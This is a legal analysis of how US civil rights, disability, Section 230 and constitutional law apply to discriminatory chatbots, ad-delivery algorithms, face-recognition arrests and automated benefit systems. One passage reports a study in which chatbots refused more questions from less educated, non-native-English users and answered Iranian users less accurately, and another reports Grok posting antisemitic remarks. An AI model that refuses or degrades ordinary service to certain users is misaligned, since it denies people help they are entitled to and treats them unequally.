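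Ellis dismissed the claim. Every business that Title II names, from inns to stadiums, occupies a physical structure, and the statute also covers businesses "physically located" inside the listed ones. He concluded that "other place of exhibition or entertainment" must also mean a physical place. Appeals courts had already held that Title II did not cover the Boy Scouts because the organisation had no close connection to a particular facility. A swimming club, however, was covered because membership gave access to a pool.

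Two decades later, a user named Amro Elansari accused Facebook of removing Muslim and Palestinian content while leaving Jewish and Israeli content up. In *Elansari v. Meta, Inc* (2024), the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal of his case, mainly because he had not shown that Facebook denied him anything it gave to other users. The judges added that Meta is not a place of public accommodation and that they "cannot extend Title II to digital venues". That statement carries limited weight because the opinion is not binding precedent, and the earlier decision that the judges thought bound them, *Ford v. Schering-Plough* (1998), concerned the disability statute. But no appeals court appears to have ruled that Title II does cover digital venues.

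The physical-facility requirement matters less for a business that also has premises. Ellis required "some connection to some specific physical facility", which a hotel's booking chatbot has. If the chatbot told people with Arabic names that the hotel was full, they could claim that the hotel had denied them rooms, and Title II lists hotels as public accommodations.

Suppose the vendor in the running example also sells its face-matching software for use in apps, where it compares a new customer's selfie with the watchlist. A Black customer whom the software wrongly blocks from a restaurant's booking app can still invoke Title II. A customer blocked by an online-only clothing seller cannot, since the seller has no premises and Title II doesn't cover clothing shops anyway. She can still sue under Section 1981, but she must prove that the discrimination was intentional.

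### Websites under the disability statute

Appeals courts disagree about whether a public accommodation under ADA Title III must have physical premises. In *Carparts* (1994), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, held that a trade association running a health insurance plan could qualify without them. The ADA lists travel services and insurance offices, whose customers often telephone or write. The judges thought it would be irrational to protect someone who bought insurance in an office but not someone who bought the same policy by phone. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, agreed in passing in 1999, giving a website as an example of a facility "in electronic space".

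The Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits require a public accommodation to be a physical place. But in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a blind customer sue over a website and app that did not work with his screen-reading software, because they connected customers to Domino's restaurants. Mondaq's *SDNY Chief Judge Holds That Standalone Website Is Not A Place* also puts the Eleventh Circuit in this group. That court ruled against a blind customer of the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie in 2021, but it vacated the decision later that year because the dispute had become moot.

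Federal trial judges in New York, all within one circuit, have disagreed about whether online services are public accommodations. In 2024 the chief federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a blind man's claim against High Brew Coffee, which sold coffee through its website, while judges in neighbouring courts had followed the First Circuit. The Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Appellant*, filed in an older case about an internet bridge club, argued that the ADA covers businesses that operate only online. JD Supra's *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025* notes that New York's federal courts have become less receptive to website cases, and that more plaintiffs may turn to state courts.

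A disabled person's rights against a chatbot therefore depend on who runs it and where she sues. In California, she could challenge a pizza chain's ordering assistant that does not work with a screen reader. She would probably lose there against a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot but has no premises open to customers, because the Ninth Circuit has held that Facebook is not a public accommodation under the ADA (Eric Goldman, *Facebook Isn't Subject to the ADA*). In Massachusetts, *Carparts* would give her a good argument against either company.

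That argument would not easily apply to race or religion. As Ellis pointed out, Title II does not mention travel services, insurance offices or "other service establishments", the words the First Circuit relied on.

### Laws that drop the physical requirement

Congress could settle the matter by amending Title II. The Equality Act, which Democrats reintroduced in the House and Senate in April 2025, would extend Title II's list of public accommodations to any establishment that provides a good, service or programme, including an "online retailer or service provider". Under the bill, an establishment need not be a physical facility. The bill is better known for adding sex to Title II's protected traits and defining it to include sexual orientation and gender identity. The House passed earlier versions in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate did not, and neither chamber has passed the current one.

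Many states already have wider laws. *Discriminatory Denial of Service* (Brody and Bickford, 2020), a survey for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, found that public accommodations laws applied to online businesses in five states (California, Colorado, New Mexico, New York and Oregon) and probably did in seventeen more. Courts in Florida and New Jersey had ruled that their states' laws did not apply to online businesses. Six states had no meaningful general public accommodations law, though Virginia has since passed one. The survey listed the District of Columbia among the unclear jurisdictions.

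The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act now defines a public accommodation to include anyone who supplies goods or services to people in the District, even if they charge nothing and have no premises there. This resolves earlier uncertainty about online services, since the definition clearly covers a free social network.

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, used this definition when it sued Meta in February 2025 over how Facebook and Instagram distribute advertisements for colleges. D.C. Superior Court's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams's order of 24 July, describes two stages. At the targeting stage, Meta and the advertiser choose an audience together. At the delivery stage, Meta alone decides which members of that audience see the advertisement, because there isn't enough space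 or money to show it to all of them.

The Equal Rights Center (2025) alleges in its complaint that Meta's delivery algorithm disproportionately shows for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. It cites a 2024 study that found this pattern, and adds that students at for-profit colleges have the largest debts and are less likely to graduate than students at public ones. The Center argues that Meta intentionally discriminates by using race or proxies for it, and that the algorithm, even if neutral, has an unlawful disparate impact.

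Similar patterns have turned up elsewhere. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports an experiment in which researchers gave Facebook job advertisements with identical targeting. Those for lumber work reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, those for supermarket cashiers one that was 85% female, and those for taxi drivers one that was 75% Black. (Brody used to lead the legal team that developed the case against Meta.)

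The Center brought the lawsuit under the District's consumer protection act. Courts there have held that a business can violate that act by breaking another District law in its dealings with consumers, and the act lets public interest organisations sue on consumers' behalf. The Center also claims under the act that Meta misled Black users by telling them it selected the most relevant advertisements. For that claim, the Center does not have to prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

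The judge denied Meta's request to dismiss the case. She called the Center's account of unequal service an "archetypal" allegation under the Human Rights Act. For the disparate impact claim, she required the Center to allege a specific practice that caused a disparity, and found that it had. Meta objected that the complaint did not state how many Black users in the District had received such advertisements, but she left that question for later in the case.

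Her reasoning on disparate impact is brief and leaves Meta's best arguments unresolved. Meta can still try to show that the delivery system is justified because it gives people advertisements they are likely to find useful. Brody answers this with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which the Supreme Court rejected a railway's argument that few Black passengers wanted seats in the dining car. The Court said that serving Black passengers on average did not justify refusing a seat to an individual passenger. The analogy is strong if Meta withholds an advertisement from a user because of his race, but weaker if it does so because he has ignored similar advertisements, since the company would then be judging him by his own behaviour.

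Meta also argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protected it because colleges had written the advertisements. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Judge Williams followed a colleague's earlier ruling that the section protects a company only from claims over harm that originates in particular third-party content. The colleges' advertisements were harmless in themselves, and the Center objected to the way Meta distributed them by race. It did not matter that Meta depended on the colleges for the advertisements it distributed.

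Other courts read Section 230 more broadly. Ellis had used it as a separate reason to reject Noah's claim. Noah wanted an order making AOL remove other people's posts, which is a publisher's job, even though he said he was suing AOL as the owner of a public accommodation. Ellis also noted that Congress had exempted certain kinds of law from Section 230, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law, but not civil rights law. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its neighbours, held in *M.P. v. Meta* that the section protects a platform's use of an algorithm to decide what to show users. If a higher court in the District adopted that view, the Center's Human Rights Act claim could well fail.

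So far the Center has won only the right to continue its case. The judge had to assume that its allegations were true, and she ordered Meta to file an answer by 14 August 2025. Brody described the case as pending that November, and there appears to have been no decision since then on whether Meta discriminated.

### Intent under California's Unruh Act

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to business establishments of every kind, so a claimant does not have to argue that a website or chatbot is a place. But unless the claim is based on an ADA violation, the claimant must prove intentional discrimination, which makes the Act harder to use against an algorithm than the District of Columbia's law.

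Samantha Liapes tested it in a suit against Facebook over life insurance advertisements that she said she did not receive because of her age and sex. The trial court dismissed the suit, reasoning that Facebook's tools were neutral and merely affected some groups more than others. In September 2023 the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Liapes had alleged that the delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender, even when an advertiser had not excluded anyone. If so, Facebook was treating people differently because of protected traits, and she did not have to show ill will toward women or older people. The court also rejected the Section 230 defence because choosing recipients in this way made Facebook "more akin to a content developer", as quoted in MediaPost's *Courts Side Against Meta In Battles Over Discriminatory Ads*. Like the order in Washington, the decision only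 allowed the case to proceed.

If Meta removed age, sex and race from its system and the gaps remained, a claimant could still argue disparate impact under the District's law, but under California's she would need evidence that Meta had chosen other inputs in order to discriminate.

Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, criticized the decision as a threat to every advertising network that uses age or gender. He also objected that insurers routinely price life insurance by both. That is a fair point about pricing, but it does not justify making a 48-year-old woman less likely to learn that a policy exists.

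The case has not made it easy to hold advertisers liable. A 37-year-old man sued Woodbury University, but not Facebook, because the university had directed its Facebook advertisements at women aged 18 to 24. According to *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn’t Get Wanted (?) Ads* (Goldman, 2025), he accused the university of helping Facebook to discriminate, but his complaint alleged that Facebook's algorithm would have discriminated whatever audience the university chose. The court therefore found that the university had not substantially assisted Facebook.

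### The 2022 housing settlement

The federal government challenged the same delivery system under the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing advertisements and does not require a "place". In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and settled the same day. It alleged that Meta's algorithms used race, sex and other protected traits to determine who saw housing advertisements. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and stopped offering a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers.

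The settlement also required Meta to change how it delivered housing advertisements. Its new system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the audience eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race, and adjusts delivery when the two differ. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the difference to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements by sex, and for 81% by race. These terms are unusually concrete because the parties negotiated how much disparity was acceptable, which a court that finds discrimination usually has to work out itself.

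Meta extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit but, as Brody points out, not to those for education, health care or insurance. This omission gave the Equal Rights Center a reason to sue in 2025. The court's power to enforce the settlement was due to end in June 2026.

### Refusals, worse answers and offensive text

The Meta cases concern which messages from other people a user sees. A chatbot writes its own messages, and it can harm people in at least three ways that the law treats differently. It may refuse to serve someone, serve one group worse than another, or produce offensive content that anyone can see.

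Refusal of service is the easiest kind of chatbot discrimination to challenge. If a bank's chatbot infers from a customer's name that he is Black and then refuses to open an account for him, he has lost a contract, and Section 1981 applies if he can prove intent. If a hotel's or restaurant's chatbot did the same, Title II would apply instead or as well. The reason for the refusal matters, because a chatbot that won't tell anyone how to make explosives treats all users alike, even when the user it refuses is a chemistry student from a minority group.

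Worse service is probably more common and harder to notice, because few users see what the chatbot tells other people. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT tested for it in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, presented in January 2026. They asked three older models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3) questions about science and common misconceptions, each preceded by a short biography of an invented user. The users varied in education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It also answered users from Iran less accurately than equally educated users from the United States.

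Newer models may behave differently, and real users seldom include a biography with their questions. But the experiment isolates the kind of difference a lawyer would look for, because the question stays the same and only the user changes. Education is not a protected trait under the laws discussed here, but Title II protects national origin, and California's Unruh Act also protects primary language.

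A user in Iran's position would still face obstacles under federal law. A general-purpose chatbot is probably not a Title II "place". Section 1981 does not cover discrimination based only on country of birth, and many federal courts would find no violation because the chatbot did serve her. Under California's Unruh Act, she could use Liapes's argument that a system which changes its answers because of a protected trait discriminates intentionally, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. No California court appears to have decided whether that argument works when the model learned the behavior in training and the company did not know. The District of Columbia's law would suit her best, because it guarantees "full and equal enjoyment" of a service and allows claims over unintended effects.

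Laws against discrimination by businesses mostly concern differences in how a business treats its customers, so they rarely apply to offensive content shown to everyone. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. Jewish users had good reason to be more distressed than others, but they received the same service. The laws could apply if a chatbot insulted only the users it identified as Jewish, because those users would be getting a worse service.

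Some discriminatory statements are unlawful no matter who reads them. The District of Columbia forbids businesses to publish advertisements or statements indicating that they will refuse service on a prohibited ground. The Fair Housing Act similarly bans housing advertisements that express a preference, such as for white tenants. A rental agent's chatbot that told every visitor "we prefer Christian families" would break the federal rule even if the agent turned no one away.

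### Section 230 and text that a chatbot writes

Section 230 protects an online service from liability for information provided by "another" person, but not for information that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing. A chatbot's operator will usually have difficulty claiming this protection because its own model composes the answer, even though the user supplies the question and other people wrote the training data.

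Two March 2026 rulings on fraudulent Facebook advertisements for shares in Chinese companies illustrate the difference. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the judge rejected the Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the advertisements. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, wrote that the decision "should be raising flags in a lot of boardrooms". In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted the advertisements, and Section 230 defeated their claim. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reports that the court later dismissed *Bouck* as well, because federal securities law displaced the claims.

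Neither case involved discrimination, but by the same reasoning, it would be easier to sue over a discriminatory answer that a chatbot writes than over discriminatory content that a feed distributes. A business that only hosts a chat between two users keeps its protection, as AOL did.

Even when Section 230 applies, it may not end a case quickly. In August 2026 an appeals court refused to throw out thousands of lawsuits accusing Meta and others of making their products harmful to young people. The court held that Section 230 provides a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026).

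### First Amendment defences

A company can also argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's answers or its choice of what to show people. If that argument succeeds, it limits what any civil rights statute can require, including a state law with a broad definition of public accommodation. In a 2003 footnote, Judge Ellis warned that making AOL censor its members might be unconstitutional.

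In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its public accommodations law to make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. The parties agreed that her sites were expressive and that she would gladly serve gay clients who wanted other things. The majority reasoned that she was refusing to express a message, not refusing a type of customer. The three dissenting justices thought she was refusing a service to gay couples and calling it speech.

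A religious publisher might rely on this decision if its chatbot declined to write vows for a same-sex wedding, regardless of who asked. It would have a much weaker case if the chatbot wrote birthday poems for everyone except users it believed to be gay, because it would be refusing them the same poem it wrote for other customers. The decision would help a bank or an online shop even less if its assistant refused to complete a purchase. Although the assistant would refuse in words, the refusal would be a kind of business decision that governments have long regulated.

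*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate content. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but five justices agreed that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to select and arrange other people's posts. They did not decide whether this is true of a feed whose algorithm responds solely to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, asked in a separate opinion whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI model decide what to remove. Meta's delivery of college advertisements looks closer to these unresolved situations than to an editor's choice of articles, especially since Meta tells users it is showing them what is relevant to them.

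Lower courts have started to consider whether the First Amendment protects generated text. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the chatbot service Character.AI was protected speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

A company that relies on the First Amendment may also weaken its defense under Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they are not information provided by someone else, so Section 230 does not cover them. A chatbot operator would find it even harder to argue that an answer is its own speech under the First Amendment but someone else's under Section 230.

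## What law binds government use of AI, and when does it reach contractors?

The Constitution applies to everything a government body does, including arresting suspects, paying benefits and checking visitors at city buildings. But the Equal Protection Clause forbids only intentional discrimination, so it does little for a claimant who can show only that a system makes more mistakes about Black people. The best-known challenges to government AI have relied on other grounds, such as the right to a fair hearing or the right not to be arrested without good reason.

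### Intent under the Equal Protection Clause

The intent rule comes from *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which Black applicants to the District of Columbia's police force challenged a written test of verbal ability that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The challengers did not claim that the police intended to discriminate, and the Supreme Court upheld the test. The Court reasoned that if unequal effects alone were enough to invalidate it, many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poor people more heavily might be invalid too.

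A year later, in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, the Court listed the kinds of evidence that can reveal a hidden purpose. A Chicago suburb with 27 Black residents among its 64,000 had refused to rezone land for a racially integrated housing project. The Court told judges to consider how unequal the effect was, the history behind the decision, the events leading up to it, any departure from normal procedures or criteria, and what officials said at the time. A claimant only has to show that race was one motivating factor, but the government can still win by proving it would have made the same decision anyway. The suburb won, having followed its usual procedure and zoned the site for single-family houses long before the developers arrived.

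*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) dealt with officials who know what effect their policy will have. Massachusetts ranked every qualified veteran above every other candidate for civil service jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. On one list, Helen Feeney ranked behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower. The legislature must have foreseen the effect on women, but the Court upheld the law. It held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

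Suppose a benefits agency buys a fraud-detection model to save money. The vendor trained it on past investigations, which concentrated on Black neighbourhoods, so the model wrongly flags Black claimants more often than white ones. The officials who bought it never thought about race. Under *Davis*, the gap in errors does not make the purchase unconstitutional. If an audit later reveals the gap and the agency keeps the model because it still saves money, that decision is probably constitutional too under *Feeney*.

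A claimant would need the kind of evidence of discriminatory intent described in *Arlington Heights*. She might show that the agency skipped a bias test its own purchasing rules required, that it used the model only in Black districts, or that an official's emails welcomed the result. Refusing a free correction after repeated warnings would also look suspicious, although a court could attribute the refusal to indifference.

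Intent is not hard to prove when an agency uses race openly. If a model takes race as an input, the agency is classifying people by race, and courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test applies even when the agency has good motives, so an agency that set a different match threshold for Black faces to equalise error rates might have to meet it. Courts apply a less strict test to distinctions based on sex, and require only a rational reason for those based on age or disability.

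### Suing a city, an officer or a federal agency

People usually enforce these rights through Section 1983, a federal civil rights law from 1871. It lets them sue any "person" who violates federal rights while acting under state authority. If they win, they can get damages, an injunction and legal fees.

States and their agencies are not "persons" under Section 1983, so someone challenging a state system usually asks for an injunction against the officials who run it. Cities are persons, but the Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that a city is not liable merely because it employs someone who broke the law. The claimant has to show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count as a policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk, which courts normally expect claimants to prove with a pattern of similar violations.

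Individual officials can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In practice, the claimant often has to find an earlier decision with similar facts. Cities have no such immunity, but a person wrongly arrested because of a new technology may still lose to the officer because no earlier case resembles hers, and to the city because it had no policy on the technology.

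Remedies against the federal government are weaker. Section 1983 does not cover federal officials acting under federal law. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man claim damages from federal narcotics agents directly under the Fourth Amendment, but the Court has since refused almost every request to extend it, and *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made further extensions very unlikely. A person harmed by a federal agency's system can ask a court to stop the practice or set aside the decision, and can sometimes claim compensation from the United States under state tort law, for example for a false arrest.

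The difference matters when federal and local agencies share a tool. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reports on a Department of Homeland Security document that outlines plans to give local police the face recognition technology used by federal immigration agents. A local detective who uses it in a burglary investigation and wrongly detains someone can be sued under Section 1983. If the same detective is deputised for immigration work and sued over that work, federal law treats him as acting under federal authority, and the claimant has only the weaker remedies.

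### Due process and unexplained scores

The Fourteenth Amendment also forbids states from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property here includes a secure public job and benefits that someone is legally entitled to. The government must normally give the person its reasons and a fair chance to respond before taking these away. Someone suing under this rule does not have to show that the government treated anyone else better.

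Houston teachers made this argument in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers partly with software from SAS Institute, which compared pupils' test results with the progress a statistical model predicted. A teacher could lose her job over a poor score. SAS treated its formulas and source code as trade secrets, so teachers could not check the calculation. The district also would not correct an individual teacher's score, because that meant rerunning the analysis for everyone, which was expensive and could change other teachers' results.

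The judge let the teachers take this claim to trial but rejected their others, including one under the Equal Protection Clause. He did not think SAS had to publish its code, but if the company kept it secret, the district might have to stop dismissing people on the basis of scores that nobody could verify. The district later settled on roughly those terms.

Similar problems had already arisen in welfare programmes. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes systems that cut or ended people's benefits because programmers had written the wrong rules into them, more often by mistake or inattention than on purpose. The systems gave people no explanation, and their lack of audit trails made it hard to find out why they had reached a decision.

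Due process is a limited substitute for discrimination law. It protects only certain interests, and a court that finds a violation normally requires a better procedure rather than a more accurate or equal system. If the Houston district had given every teacher the formula and a proper hearing, it could have kept using a score that was harsher on Black teachers, unless someone could prove intentional discrimination or win a claim under the employment statutes.

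### Arrests based on a face match

The Fourth Amendment forbids police to arrest someone without probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. A person of any race who is arrested because of a false face match may have a claim on this basis.

In Detroit, software wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match for a man on a watch shop's security video from 2018. The police arrested him. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) alleges that officers later admitted the computer was wrong. The ACLU had sued the detective, the city and its police chief on Williams's behalf in 2021. According to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the suit alleged that the detective left facts out of the warrant application, misleading the magistrate who approved the arrest, and that the city had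 no policy on police use of face recognition.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, agreeing to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people solely because of a face match (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The police must also review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they used the technology, and tell a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. Williams is Black, and his lawyers argued that the technology is racially biased. But his claim about the warrant did not depend on that argument, so a white man arrested on the same evidence could have made the same claim.

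The settlement also bars arrests based on photo line-ups that come from a face search. Such a line-up can look like independent confirmation when it is not. ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition* explains that a false match is often someone who resembles the suspect. A witness choosing between this lookalike and several random people will tend to pick the lookalike.

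Richard Dillon was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match, according to the suit he joined in June 2026. The software matched him to a man accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and a restaurant employee then picked him out of a line-up. The police allegedly did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, though Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

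A ruling in Kentucky on 6 November 2026 should make such cases easier to bring. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage, finding good reason to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the detective, who denies wrongdoing, can still contest the facts.

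Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, makes a similar claim against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives. Police arrested her in July 2025 for thefts from banks in the Fargo area, but she says she had never been to North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her $10 million suit, filed in September 2026. An investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo had run a search on a photograph from the thief's fake identity card, and the software suggested Lipps. She alleges that the Fargo detective then asked for a warrant without investigating properly, although her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the security video. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee, and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

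The detective did not run the search himself, but that may not protect him, because the claim concerns what he did with the result. To win against the city, Lipps has to connect her arrest to how it trained or supervised officers. She alleges that the police department knew of the danger and did nothing. The size of any award is also uncertain, because part of her detention in Tennessee overlapped with proceedings over alleged probation violations in an unrelated case.

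### Disabled people and public services

ADA Title II covers all state and local government services, from courts and jails to benefits offices, whether or not they receive federal money. Like businesses under Title III, state and local bodies must make reasonable changes for disabled people and communicate effectively with them, within similar limits. Federal agencies have similar duties under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973.

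Suppose a state benefits office replaces its telephone staff with a voice assistant that confirms callers' identities by comparing their speech with a recording. The assistant keeps rejecting a man whose speech has changed since a stroke. He asks to prove his identity another way, and the office refuses. An equal protection claim would probably fail, because the office has a rational reason for checking identities and did not set out to exclude him. But under ADA Title II, he can seek an order requiring the office to offer an alternative, and he does not have to prove hostility.

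Unlike Title III of the ADA, Title II also allows private claimants to win damages. Most courts award them only if the public body was deliberately indifferent, meaning roughly that it knew someone's rights were probably at risk and failed to act. The caller's complaints would help him show this, because after the first few the office could no longer deny knowing about the problem.

### When a private business counts as a state actor

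These constitutional rules do not normally bind private businesses, but courts treat a few private parties as state actors because they are so involved with the government. In *Burton v. Wilmington Parking Authority* (1961), a coffee shop in Delaware refused to serve a Black customer, William Burton. The shop rented space in a car park that a state agency had built and owned. The agency needed rent from shops to pay for the building, and the coffee shop benefited from the parking. The Supreme Court held that the two were so interdependent that the coffee shop had to obey the Equal Protection Clause. The agency could have required equal treatment in the lease, and its failure to do so did not release it from its own duty.

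The Court took a narrower approach in *Moose Lodge No. 107 v. Irvis* (1972). A private club in Pennsylvania had refused to serve K. Leroy Irvis, a Black state legislator who came as a member's guest. He argued that the state was involved because it had given the club one of a limited number of liquor licences. The Court disagreed, reasoning that states license or regulate almost every business, so treating that as enough would make nearly all of them state actors. The club also owned its building, whereas the coffee shop had rented from a public landlord.

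*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) shows how narrow the doctrine has become. New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The non-profit suspended two producers who had made a film criticising it, and they sued under the First Amendment. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the non-profit was not a state actor. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion described three main ways a private party can become one: it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, such as running elections; the government compels it to take a particular action; or it acts jointly with the government. Running the channels met none of these tests, even under a contract and heavy regulation.

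*Burton* remains good law, but later courts have mostly confined it to similar facts. If the restaurant in the running example rented space in a city-owned car park that depended on the rent, a visitor could argue that the restaurant is a state actor. This would help her less than it helped Burton, because Title II of the Civil Rights Act now covers restaurants, and she would still have to prove intent to discriminate.

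### The contractors behind Michigan's fraud system

Michigan provides the fullest test so far of whether companies that build an automated government system can be liable under the Constitution. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could decide claims without staff by following chains of fixed rules called logic trees. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the rules produced a finding of fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. The agency could then take money from the claimant's wages and tax refunds. Around August 2015 the agency switched off the automatic decisions after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. That November the federal Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal rules.

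Several claimants sued state officials and private contractors. SAS, whose scores the Houston teachers had challenged, was an early defendant, but the later rulings concerned FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. FAST adapted its commercial software for the agency, trained the staff and created templates for letters to claimants. CSG managed the project and helped write the specification, which called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention".

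The suit originally included due process, equal protection and Fourth Amendment claims. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, allowed the due process claims against state officials to continue. The parties then agreed to drop the equal protection and Fourth Amendment claims, according to records from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, so the court never decided whether MiDAS discriminated.

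Both contractors argued that they were not state actors. The trial judge, David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, rejected that argument in December 2020 and held that the claimants' injuries were "fairly traceable" to both companies. He rejected it again in his 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, which refused the companies' requests to end the case before trial. Most of what he wrote about the companies in that opinion concerned whether they had caused the harm.

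CSG said the agency had made the final decisions. Lawson replied that agencies can be expected to follow the advice of experts they hire. CSG had recommended that, when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good figures, the agency estimate the claimant's earnings by spreading them evenly over a period. It had also urged the agency to emphasise that it could find fraud when someone failed to respond. The agency ignored CSG's proposal for clearer questionnaires, but a jury could find that wrongful fraud decisions were a foreseeable result of CSG's other advice.

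Lawson thought FAST had a better argument, because it might have had very little control over the agency's policies. But its employees had taken part in development meetings, there was conflicting evidence about whether they had helped word the letters, and the company had agreed to share responsibility for complying with the law. FAST also said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, but Lawson held that this defence protects people who rely on a law that later changes, not people who say they were following orders. He held that private companies could not claim qualified immunity, which the state officials had claimed.

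One claimant, Hyon Pak, lost. He had received older, clearer questionnaires, and the evidence showed that employees had decided his case. A contractor's liability can therefore depend largely on whether its software or a person made the decision.

These rulings allowed the remaining claims to go to a jury but did not hold either company liable, and a trial judge's decisions do not bind other courts. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action that other claimants had brought in state court under the state constitution.

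### The case for treating vendors as state actors

*AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) argues that courts should generally apply constitutional duties to vendors whose AI systems directly influence government decisions. It describes an "accountability gap" in which officials may not understand how a system reached its result, while the vendor, which does, can say that only governments have constitutional duties. The paper relies on the same three routes that *Halleck* described, arguing that a vendor can perform a core government function, carry out a decision the government requires, or take part in that decision jointly with officials.

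The Supreme Court's decision in *West v. Atkins* (1988) supports treating the contractors as state actors. It held that a private doctor working under contract in a state prison was a state actor because the state had a constitutional duty to provide medical care and had delegated it to him. Michigan's agency similarly had to decide people's benefits fairly and left many of those decisions to software that contractors had designed.

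But a government contract alone does not make a company subject to the Constitution. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit considered a suit by employees of Smucker's, a food company that supplied the federal government. Smucker's had refused them religious exemptions from a vaccine requirement for contractors. Bradley's *Smucker's Out of a Jam* (2023) quotes the court's remark that "making jam is simply not a government function". The company had not acted jointly with the government or been compelled to refuse the exemptions. A software vendor could likewise argue that writing code is not a government function. *Halleck* strengthens that argument because it requires a function to be traditionally and exclusively governmental, and private companies have always written software for all sorts of customers.

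The objection is stronger for some vendors than for others. A company that sells the same face-matching product to shops and cities, and has no say in how they use it, resembles Smucker's. A company that chooses the criteria for fraud, drafts the accusation and designs the system to send it without human review much more closely resembles the prison doctor. Crawford and Schultz's proposal is most persuasive for the second company. If courts extended it to every supplier, a small firm could face constitutional claims over decisions it never saw, without the immunity that officials have.

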